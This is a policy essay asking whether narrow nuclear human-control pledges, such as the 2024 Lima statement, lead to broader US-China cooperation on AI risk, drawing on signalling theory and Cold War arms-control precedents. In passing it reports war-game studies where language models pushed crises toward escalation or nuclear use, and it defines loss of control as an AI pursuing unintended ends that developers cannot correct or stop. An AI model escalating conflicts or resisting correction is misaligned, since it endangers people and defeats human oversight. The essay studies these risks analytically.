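# Do pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons lead to wider cooperation on AI risk?

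## What do the nuclear human-control pledges say?

A nuclear human-control pledge is a state's declaration that humans will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made such a pledge in 2022, as armed forces were bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into intelligence analysis, targeting and missile warning. Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China made a joint pledge in Lima on 16 November 2024, in a single sentence affirming the need for human control over nuclear use (the Lima statement).

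The pledge is brief and not legally binding, and leaders give up little by making it, since none appears to want a machine to make the launch decision. Some officials and analysts value it mainly because two rivals that agree on this may find it easier to agree on other dangers from AI. Others suspect that it uses up political will, makes AI a matter of military security, or exposes AI talks to the hard bargaining of arms control. To judge whether it leads to wider cooperation on AI risk, we first need to know what the states promised, and those promises make sense only in light of the steps between a warning and a launch order.

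### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Governments keep the details secret, and countries use the term differently. In China it refers mainly to the software behind technical command systems, while in the United States it covers everything from situational awareness to the management of forces, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The description below follows the American system because it is the best documented.

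The process starts with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch and radars that track objects in flight. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) describes the existing American systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking objects and human operators interpreting the data. AI could help filter this data better. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Analysts have also proposed software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or that detects abnormal readings from a faulty sensor.

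The next stage is warning, when officers judge whether the signals amount to an attack. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the alarm as an error. Better software might have prevented the false alarm, but Agahi points out that recognizing a threat is harder than recognizing a launch, because it depends on a political and military context that an AI system may lack. Developers also have little real data for training such a system because, as Su and colleagues observe, the world has had few nuclear crises.

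The President then confers with senior commanders and advisers, who describe the attack and lay out the options. AI that filters warnings, analyzes data or proposes options while a human still decides is called decision support, and it could matter most at this step. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the text-generating systems behind modern chatbots, showed a potential to push a crisis toward escalation or nuclear use. Simulations are weak evidence about how a real president would treat such advice, but they do show that leaving the final decision to a human does not determine what advice that human receives.

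The decision to launch belongs to the President alone. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president who wanted to launch before the first warheads landed would have to trust the warning almost at once. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, states, however, that the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it, because its forces can absorb a first strike and still respond. Officials expected to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

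Finally, the order travels to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check that it is authentic and carry it out. AI could be used here too, to validate messages or defend the networks against hackers. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the American defense analysts Scharre and Depp name cybersecurity for NC3 as one area where the Pentagon is already making progress with AI.

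### The wording of 2022 and 2024

The first pledge came from three allies, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 29 July 2022, shortly before a conference to review the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, they submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), in which they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on using nuclear weapons. They prefaced the promise with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", so it made an existing practice public and did not require them to change it. They also committed to procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and weigh courses of action. The paper does not mention AI.

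The American version followed within three months, when the Pentagon released its review on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for lawmakers, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In the review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This sentence does not mention AI either. It closes a passage about accidental and unauthorized launch, after assurances about alert levels and technical safeguards, and the Pentagon evidently saw it as another safeguard against such launches.

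The United States Congress addressed AI and nuclear deterrence in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense authorization act that sets policy for the armed forces. The law firm K&L Gates reports in *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) that the committees released the final bill on 7 December 2024 and that the President signed it before the end of the year, a few weeks after Lima. In the section, Congress welcomes AI as a way to secure early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons work, but urges care that the tools do not expose the arsenal to compromise. Congress then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human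 actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use.

*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, presents the section as the first American policy on AI in NC3 and as a guarantee that final authorization stays human. The section is weaker than a guarantee, because its operative verb is "should" and it contains no penalty, reporting duty or test that a system must pass.

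Every version of the pledge keeps the decision to launch under human control, but none keeps AI out of the advice that leads up to it. The 2022 texts go furthest because "informing" also covers warning and analysis. Even so, an officer who reads a machine's assessment and passes it on would arguably satisfy them. The Lima statement is narrower. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) quotes the two presidents as stressing "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not cover how leaders inform that decision. Governments have also not defined which actions count as critical. This is why the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn a "broad political principle" into operational safeguards.

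### American policy since January 2025

President Donald Trump's administration, in office since January 2025, does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2022 review or withdrawn the promise in it, and Section 1638 remains the stated policy of Congress unless lawmakers change it. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has repeated the substance of the pledge. He says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that AI will help humans with key decisions and will not replace them. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding with China about military AI in general. This covers more than nuclear launch, but "involving" humans is a looser standard than leaving them in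 control.

Practice has changed more than the pledge's wording. In a 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball takes this as a sign that effective human control is at risk. Scharre and Depp, writing three months after the commander spoke, judge that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence and office work.

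The two accounts can both be true, because AI can be integral to how Strategic Command sifts its data without having a large part in nuclear warning or launch. Correll's written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* list six responsibilities for the command, including NC3 and global strike. The trend is still toward more AI. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that human analysts miss.

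On 10 June 2026 the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill for fiscal 2027 with provisions on autonomous weapons and AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that stresses human judgment and responsibility while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the bill would specify testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository for incident reports. A summary on the website PolicyRisk lists letting AI decide a nuclear launch among the prohibited uses. If enacted in that form, the bill would turn a statement of policy into a ban, while keeping decision support legal.

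### Why frontier AI is a different problem

Diplomats class the pledge as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary and usually non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test. The 2022 review gives two American examples, which are aiming strategic missiles at the open ocean day to day and loading each land-based missile with a single warhead. An inspector could count the warheads on a missile, but nobody outside a government can watch what happens in its command posts during a crisis. A promise about human control is therefore a statement of intent that rivals can do very little to check.

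The hoped-for wider cooperation is on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who work on these risks commonly sort them into three categories. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Malfunction is when a model fails at a task someone relies on it to do. Loss of control is when an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it.

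A launch rule does little to reduce the risks of AI misuse or loss of control. To keep the nuclear pledge, a government only has to instruct its own armed forces about launches, which it already reserves to its leader. But private companies build most frontier models and sell them to the public, so a government that wanted to reduce misuse or loss of control would have to require firms to test models before release, secure the model files and report incidents, and perhaps limit what they may train. The incentives also differ. A president loses no military advantage by insisting on making the launch decision personally, whereas a state that slows its AI developers may fall behind a rival that does not.

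The word "control" means different things in the pledge and in discussions of frontier AI. In the pledge, it means a chain of command in which a person has the final say over using a nuclear weapon. Loss of control over frontier AI is a failure to govern the system itself, and it could happen in a laboratory with no weapon involved. The two problems overlap in one case, when a military uses a frontier model for decision support and the model gives a wrong or manipulated assessment. The pledge does not address decision support.

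American legislation already treats human control of nuclear weapons and broader AI risk separately. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, notes that the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, including artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the full range of human abilities. The act also calls for a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. A one-sentence promise about launch authority doesn't cover how to test a model or what to do with the result.

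### Main events, 2022–2026

- 3 January 2022: The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.
- 29 July 2022: The United States, Britain and France pledge human control over nuclear use.
- 27 October 2022: The Pentagon repeats the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review.
- 16 February 2023: Washington includes the pledge in a draft declaration on military AI.
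- November 2023: Washington opens the final declaration to other states without the nuclear sentence.
- 9–10 September 2024: Over 60 countries, China not among them, endorse a military AI blueprint that contains the pledge.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use in Lima.
- December 2024: Section 1638 becomes law in the United States.
- February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expires.
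- 10 June 2026: A Senate committee approves rules on human judgment in military AI.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree on a channel for warnings about AI incidents.
- 20 November 2026: Bessent reports a Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions.

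## How could a narrow pledge lead to wider cooperation?

The gateway argument is that a narrow pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, which is easy to make, makes wider cooperation on AI more likely. Its most prominent advocate is Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when Biden and Xi met in Lima. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that the Lima statement was not an easy win, though it can look like one. It took more than a year to negotiate, because Chinese officials are wary of American proposals for reducing risk and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly with Russia to agree with the United States. In Sullivan's view, the statement showed that the two leading AI powers can manage a danger together while competing hard.

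He wants the two governments to build on the statement with regular talks between senior officials, though he accepts that these may be modest at first. He wants the talks to cover far more than nuclear launch, including terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or new bioweapons, military systems that accidentally start a conflict, automated trading that crashes a market and, further ahead, powerful systems that pursue aims their creators did not intend.

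The argument is strongest if it claims only that the pledge makes the next agreement somewhat easier to reach. Because the pledge requires so little of the states that make it, even a small effect would justify it. A critic would then have to show that the effect is close to zero or that the pledge has hidden drawbacks. But Sullivan, who helped bring about the statement, offers little evidence for the effect. To show that the two powers can manage AI risk, he relies mainly on the statement itself and an earlier meeting in Geneva, which he says produced no significant results.

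A pledge could make the next agreement easier to reach in at least four ways. It could give each government information about the other's intentions, get officials used to working together, provide wording that later agreements can extend, or make it politically easier at home for leaders to keep talking. Any one of these could work even if the others fail.

### Information about intentions

Two states that would both prefer restraint can still end up in an arms race because each fears the other would exploit its restraint. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A pledge could ease it by making each side more confident that the other wants to cooperate.

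In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* says that one side begins by making small conciliatory moves on its own, announcing them in advance. If the rival reciprocates, the first side takes a larger step, so it accepts more risk only as the rival responds. Osgood also wanted the moves to vary in kind, so that the process would not depend on a single issue.

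The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France fits this procedure better than the Lima statement does. The three governments made it on their own and asked for nothing in return, and China's assent two years later could be seen as reciprocation. But Osgood's moves were supposed to be concessions, and the three governments were only putting an existing practice in writing. His procedure also calls for a riskier second step, so more statements about human control would not continue it.

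Freeman's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (2025) applies a similar idea to Washington and Beijing. She lists steps that either government could take alone, rates their cost as low, moderate or high, and argues that the lower-cost steps could create the conditions for harder ones. Most of the lower-cost steps require little more than a statement by a leader. Freeman expects the stronger side would have to start, and notes that in tense periods China has usually preferred to respond to American initiatives.

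A state with bad intentions can also take an easy first step, so such a step may do little to reassure others. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains reassurance through costly signals, which are acts that reveal intentions because an insincere state would be unlikely to perform them. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

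Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two players meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a partner who cooperates. A hostile player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits its partner. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates and its partner does not, and both players get 0 if neither cooperates. Neither player knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

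Suppose a benign player believes its partner is also benign with probability *t*. In the final round it expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from refusing, so it cooperates only if *t* is at least one half. A hostile player therefore has a reason to cooperate in the first round, to win trust it can exploit in the second. By pretending, it loses 1 point at first-round stakes, whoever the partner is, and gains 2 points in the second round if the partner is benign. If *t* is 0.30, the average gain is 0.6 points, so pretending is worthwhile whenever first-round stakes are less than 60 percent of second-round stakes.

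A first step can also be too large. With the same payoffs and level of trust, a benign player refuses to go first if the opening stakes are more than one and a half times those that follow. Between the two limits, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so each learns whether the other is benign. This range shifts toward smaller stakes as trust falls but never disappears, so Kydd concluded that two benign states can always find a signal that works, however little they trust each other at first.

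When Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play the game in a laboratory, intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd's theory implies, but the volunteers cooperated much less often than it implies. Even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt, and low initial trust was a serious obstacle. Governments may behave differently from laboratory volunteers, but they also have more to lose from misplaced trust.

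Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much a human-control pledge can reveal. Suppose American officials think there is a 0.30 chance that China is sincere, in the sense that it wants to reduce AI risks jointly and would not exploit American restraint. A sincere China would make the pledge with probability 0.95. An insincere China would do so with probability 0.80, because the pledge costs it little and makes it look responsible. The numbers are only illustrative. Once China has pledged, the chance that it is sincere is

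(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.34.

The pledge has moved the officials' belief by about four percentage points. A more demanding step, such as letting foreign experts test a country's most capable models, could move it further. If a sincere state would take that step with probability 0.90 and an insincere one with probability 0.20, the officials' belief would rise to 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.66. In Kydd's game with the payoffs above, that is high enough for a benign player to cooperate when the stakes are high, while the belief after the pledge alone is too low.

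How much a step should change other states' confidence that a state is sincere depends on how much likelier a sincere state is to take it than an insincere one. The ratio is 1.19 for the easy pledge and 4.5 for the harder step. It would take nine easy pledges to match the harder step, and even nine is too few, because an insincere state that was happy to sign the first would probably sign the rest.

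Refusing this easy pledge would have revealed much more about China than agreeing to it did. With the same numbers, the probability that China was sincere would have fallen from 0.30 to about 0.10. American officials may have welcomed its assent after a year of delay partly because it ruled out this bad sign.

Sullivan would object that the pledge had a downside for China, because it visibly set China apart from Russia. That could make the pledge a better signal of China's intentions, but only if the downside would have deterred an insincere China more than a sincere one.

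| Step by China | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pledge | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Pledge that costs both kinds of state equally | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Pledge that deters an insincere state more | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Costlier step | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

If friction with Moscow made both kinds of China equally less willing to agree, American officials would have learned no more from the pledge than from one that caused no friction. There is some reason to think friction would more strongly deter a China with no interest in working with Washington, which would gain little from annoying Moscow. China's agreement therefore suggests that it put some value on its relationship with Washington. But a China that hoped to lull Washington might have accepted the same friction. Even if friction did deter an uncooperative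 China more, the probability that China is cooperative stays below one half.

Another limit is that a state would make and keep this pledge whether or not it was willing to hold back its AI developers. Years of compliance would therefore be little evidence of whether China would do so, and China learned even less from the pledge about the United States, which had already published the same policy in 2022.

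### Working habits and contacts

On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, Sullivan said that the Biden administration had combined intense competition with intensive diplomacy, and that if the two countries "continue to build the muscles for it", this approach could survive even very powerful AI. He also thought that working out how to handle immediate dangers such as cyberattacks would leave people better prepared for existential ones. That second point was mostly about building consensus within the United States, but the reasoning carries over to diplomacy.

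The theory that narrow cooperation can widen comes from the study of European integration. In the 1950s the American political scientist Ernst Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had placed two industries under a common authority. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) explains his idea of spillover, the tendency of cooperation in one sector to create pressure for cooperation in others. For example, a common market in coal and steel would not work well if separate national transport policies held up raw materials. Haas expected businesses, trade unions and political parties to see the benefits and press for more cooperation. His colleague Leon Lindberg put more weight on the thousands of officials who met in working groups and committees, and expected them to get used to solving problems together.

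The nuclear pledge seems to create little of the first kind of pressure. A president can keep the launch decision in human hands without agreeing with China on anything else, whereas a common steel market works poorly without cooperation on transport. The pledge could still lead to wider cooperation. To know whether a human really controls the decision, officials would have to examine the AI that supports it, then agree on how to test such systems, and by then they would be discussing the same models that worry people outside the military. But this pressure would arise only if the two governments tried to define or check what they promised, and neither has publicly begun to.

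Lindberg's mechanism needs frequent meetings over a long period, and preferably an institution whose staff want cooperation to grow. The European Commission had such a staff, which built ties with national officials and interest groups. The United States and China have nothing comparable. The American officials who negotiated the Lima statement also lost their jobs nine weeks later, when the Biden administration left office. Any habits they had formed could survive only through career staff or their Chinese counterparts.

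Haas questioned how widely his theory applied, asking in *International Integration* (1961) whether the methods developed in Brussels and Luxembourg could work in Africa and Asia, or at the United Nations. Niemann and Schmitter agree with critics that the theory presumes developed economies and democratic governments. They also recount that the French president, Charles de Gaulle, effectively paralysed the Community in 1965 and 1966, and that by the mid-1970s Haas had called his own theory obsolete. Scholars returned to it when integration resumed in the 1980s. Officials' habits can apparently sustain cooperation for years, but not when a leader is determined to stop it.

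### Shared wording

Once two presidents have accepted a phrase, their staff can use it again without reopening the argument, and they can apply it to other things. Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" could be extended to the advice that informs the decision, then to military AI, and eventually to AI in general. Haas observed something similar in Europe, where negotiators looked for compromises on new subjects partly to protect what they had already agreed.

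This mechanism requires neither trust nor the same staff, so it could work after a change of government. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees a possible case in China's official account of the Trump–Xi meeting in September 2026, which affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". She thinks this wording echoes the 2024 statement.

It is weak evidence on its own, because "human control" was a stock phrase before Lima, and the three Western governments had used it in 2022. The wider version is also vaguer. The Lima statement concerns one decision by one leader, while the 2026 phrase could refer to anything from a weapon to a chatbot. Governments can also apply the phrase to new subjects without doing more about them. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the incident channel agreed at the same meeting include no means of enforcement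 or verification.

### Political permission at home

A leader who negotiates with a rival risks being called weak. A pledge that hardly anyone could oppose may lower that risk by giving the next official who proposes talks an uncontroversial precedent to cite. Sullivan describes power in China as increasingly concentrated in Xi's hands, so Xi's approval of a pledge may make it safer for officials there to pursue the subject.

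Freeman rates how politically difficult different steps would be, which gives a rough guide to how much room there was in Washington for cooperation with China. She rates routine diplomacy and more meetings between leaders as easy for the United States, because years of hard-line policy have made talks about managing tension easier to defend. She rates an agreement on military uses of AI as difficult, because it would seem to contradict the controls on AI exports to China that majorities in both parties support, and critics would accuse the President of going soft on Xi. For China, joining talks on guidelines for military AI is politically easy.

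She published these ratings in June 2025, seven months after Lima, and her assessment gives no sign that the statement had made a military AI agreement respectable in Washington. This is one analyst's judgment, and Sullivan's argument requires only that the statement made it acceptable to talk, which is easier than making an agreement acceptable. But a precedent set by Biden was also awkward for Trump to cite. Trump's own liking for deals between leaders, which Freeman counts among the conditions that favor reassurance, may have mattered more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that after the two presidents met in May 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. By then the administration clearly felt free to discuss AI with China, whatever the reason.

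### What to look for afterwards

The most important cooperation would cover risks far removed from nuclear launch. Before the first round of the new US–China dialogue, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington policy institute, argued that the two countries should discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models, despite their lack of trust. Such talks alone would not confirm the gateway argument, because an alarming new model or a trade summit could have prompted them without any pledge. To tell whether the pledge contributed, we have to look at the cooperation's timing, channel, participants, wording and subjects, since each mechanism would leave its own pattern.

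| Mechanism | Timing | Channel | People | Wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about intentions | Governments accept more risk soon after the pledge | Any | Officials who assess the rival revise their view and cite the pledge | No particular phrase | Larger steps that require trust |
| Working habits and contacts | Meetings continue without long gaps | The one that produced the pledge, or its successor | The same officials, or staff they trained | Terms from earlier drafts | Neighboring subjects first, such as decision support |
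| Shared wording | Possible even after years of silence | Any, including international forums | Newcomers can use it | The phrase from Lima returns and covers more | Widens step by step from nuclear launch |
| Political permission | After leaders endorse the pledge in public | Summits and other visible meetings | Politicians defend talks by citing the pledge | References to the precedent | Any subject that critics at home will tolerate |

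Timing is easy to establish but also easy to misread. By Sullivan's account, the Geneva meeting on AI risk took place earlier in 2024 than the Lima statement, so the meeting cannot be a result of the pledge, though contacts made there may have helped to produce the pledge. A long gap between a pledge and later cooperation would be strong evidence against the idea that the pledge led to cooperation through working habits, but almost no evidence against the idea that it did so through shared wording.

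Evidence about individual officials is harder to find but more useful. If an official who distrusted China before November 2024 cited the pledge as a reason to go further, that would be good evidence for the first mechanism. A speech that mentions Lima as a precedent is weaker evidence, because politicians often look for a precedent after they have decided what to do. The gateway argument is that the pledge leads to cooperation beyond nuclear weapons, so further nuclear promises would show only that the first one was easy to repeat. An agreement on testing frontier models, reached by officials who began with the nuclear pledge, would be the kind of result Sullivan hopes for.

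## Have small first steps led to larger agreements before?

People hoped that small agreements would lead to larger ones long before the debate about AI. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals, known as the hotline. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that "more encompassing measures will follow".

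Larger agreements followed several modest Cold War agreements. But a crisis or a new leader could have produced both the small step and the large one, so we need to ask how each larger agreement came about, as well as when.

### The hotline

Before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both superpowers had proposed better communications as part of plans for general and complete disarmament, but Moscow would not separate the idea from the rest of its plan. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, recounts how the crisis changed this. That December, Washington offered a list of measures that the two sides could adopt together or one at a time, and six months later they signed the hotline agreement.

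Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the two powers and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline can't have been an important cause of the treaty, because talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the breakthrough to secret messages between the three leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy. Mutz (2016), in *The CSCE up to the End of the Cold War*, traces both agreements to the shock of the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

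The superpowers began talks on limiting strategic weapons (SALT) in November 1969, more than six years after the hotline agreement. The influence we can document ran from these talks to the hotline. The SALT delegations set up a working group that led to a 1971 agreement to add satellite circuits to the hotline. The hotline was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet movements. But there is little sign that it made the larger treaties more likely, and Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, acknowledges that nobody can rerun history without hotlines to measure their effect.

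### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. They agreed to avoid collisions, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to give notice of dangerous activities, and to meet every year to review the agreement.

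This small step led to another. According to FAS, the first meeting of the agreement's consultative committee produced a protocol, signed in May 1973, that extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. Eleven other NATO members also adopted the idea and made similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

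The annual meeting also survived a crisis. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around an American ship, the *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that American admirals considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the way to seek redress for violations, and that Moscow might call a postponement a breach of the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the usual sightseeing. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the United States raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed some of its own procedures after Soviet complaints.

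This is the clearest case of a small agreement growing, but it grew only to cover related subjects. It never limited the number of ships or weapons, and it did not lead to the first SALT agreements, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the same summit.

### From Helsinki to limits on armies

In August 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War and neutral Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act, a document on security, economic relations and human rights that was not legally binding. Its military measures were modest. The most important, according to the Centre for European Reform (2025), was a commitment to give at least 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional.

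Eleven years later, in Stockholm, the same group of states made invitations to observers compulsory and gave each state the right to inspect military activities on another's territory. Mutz reports that Warsaw Pact countries invited Western observers more times in the first year than in the whole previous decade. In November 1990 the 22 members of the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft and let them verify each other's compliance.

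According to Valls in *From the first basket of the CSCE to the politico-military dimension*, the Helsinki Final Act provided for follow-up meetings, the Madrid meeting agreed in 1983 to hold the Stockholm conference, and the Vienna meeting launched the negotiations on conventional forces in 1989. This is the best documentary evidence among the cases here that a weak, voluntary measure developed into a binding treaty.

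Even so, meetings alone did not produce the treaty. The first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade, achieved nothing. The Stockholm conference made little progress for two and a half years. Its participants then settled the substance in two months, almost entirely on Western terms, because Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. The two alliances also held separate talks in Vienna on reducing forces in central Europe, from 1973 until 1989, without agreeing on reductions. Under Gorbachev, the new negotiations reached agreement in 20 months.

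Mutz warns against crediting the Helsinki process with everything that followed, since governments may have carried out only what they wanted to do anyway. He also argues that the Final Act was possible only because the two sides had already settled larger disputes over Poland's western border and the status of East Germany and Berlin. If he is right, larger agreements led to the smaller one, the reverse of the gateway argument. Most plausibly, the Helsinki process could not create a willingness to disarm, but it gave Gorbachev a forum and ready-made proposals once he was willing.

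### Biological weapons before chemical weapons

States tried for years to ban chemical and biological weapons in one agreement, and made progress in 1971 when they agreed to deal with biological weapons first. The resulting convention, opened for signature in April 1972, is described in its text as a "first possible step" toward a ban on chemical weapons. Its Article IX also obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith toward an early agreement on chemical weapons, as Tuzmukhamedov explains in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…*, an introductory note for the United Nations.

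The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, nearly 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. Article IX of the earlier treaty committed its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. This gave any government that wanted the talks a legal argument for continuing them, which neither the US-Soviet hotline nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement did. However, the Cold War had ended by 1993, and Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran. Either event could explain the timing better than Article IX, which had been in force since 1975.

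The first convention, on biological weapons, still has no system for verifying compliance. The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* says that several states regretted this omission as soon as the negotiations ended in September 1971. The parties later spent years negotiating a protocol to add verification, without success. The larger Chemical Weapons Convention made this harder. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American ambassador to the protocol talks, who called that convention an "albatross" around their neck because many delegations treated it as the model for a very different problem.

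### The partial test ban

Kennedy called the 1963 test ban "an important first step", according to *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspectors. Burr and Montford show that the two sides came close to agreeing on inspections. Washington at first wanted about 20 a year, later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient, and under Kennedy considered 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. Neither side would close the gap, so they banned tests everywhere except underground.

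Testing then moved underground and continued for decades. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after 1963, according to figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The United States averaged about 18 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 24 a year from 1964 to 1992. States did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996. It is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine required states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

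Critics of the 1963 treaty argue that it weakened the demand for a full ban, and there are two reasons to take this seriously. First, Wittner writes in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* that popular pressure to halt testing declined once radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, was no longer a major concern. Second, the treaty's supporters had to win over the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated it in the Senate. The Chiefs agreed on the condition that the White House meet their demands on future testing, and that commitment made a full ban harder to reach.

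However, attempts to agree on a full test ban had already failed before the partial ban succeeded, and a full ban might have taken just as long without the partial one. Wittner sees the treaty as a turning point that proved arms control was feasible and opened the way for later agreements. But he does not separate its influence from that of the protest movement, and his list of later agreements includes the strategic arms treaties that others trace to the Cuban crisis. The treaty did end American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which was worthwhile even if it did not lead to further agreements.

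The test ban also shows that a promise of further talks guarantees little. In the preamble, the parties said they were determined to continue negotiating toward an end to all tests, but they took 33 years to agree on a treaty banning them.

### American and Chinese channels

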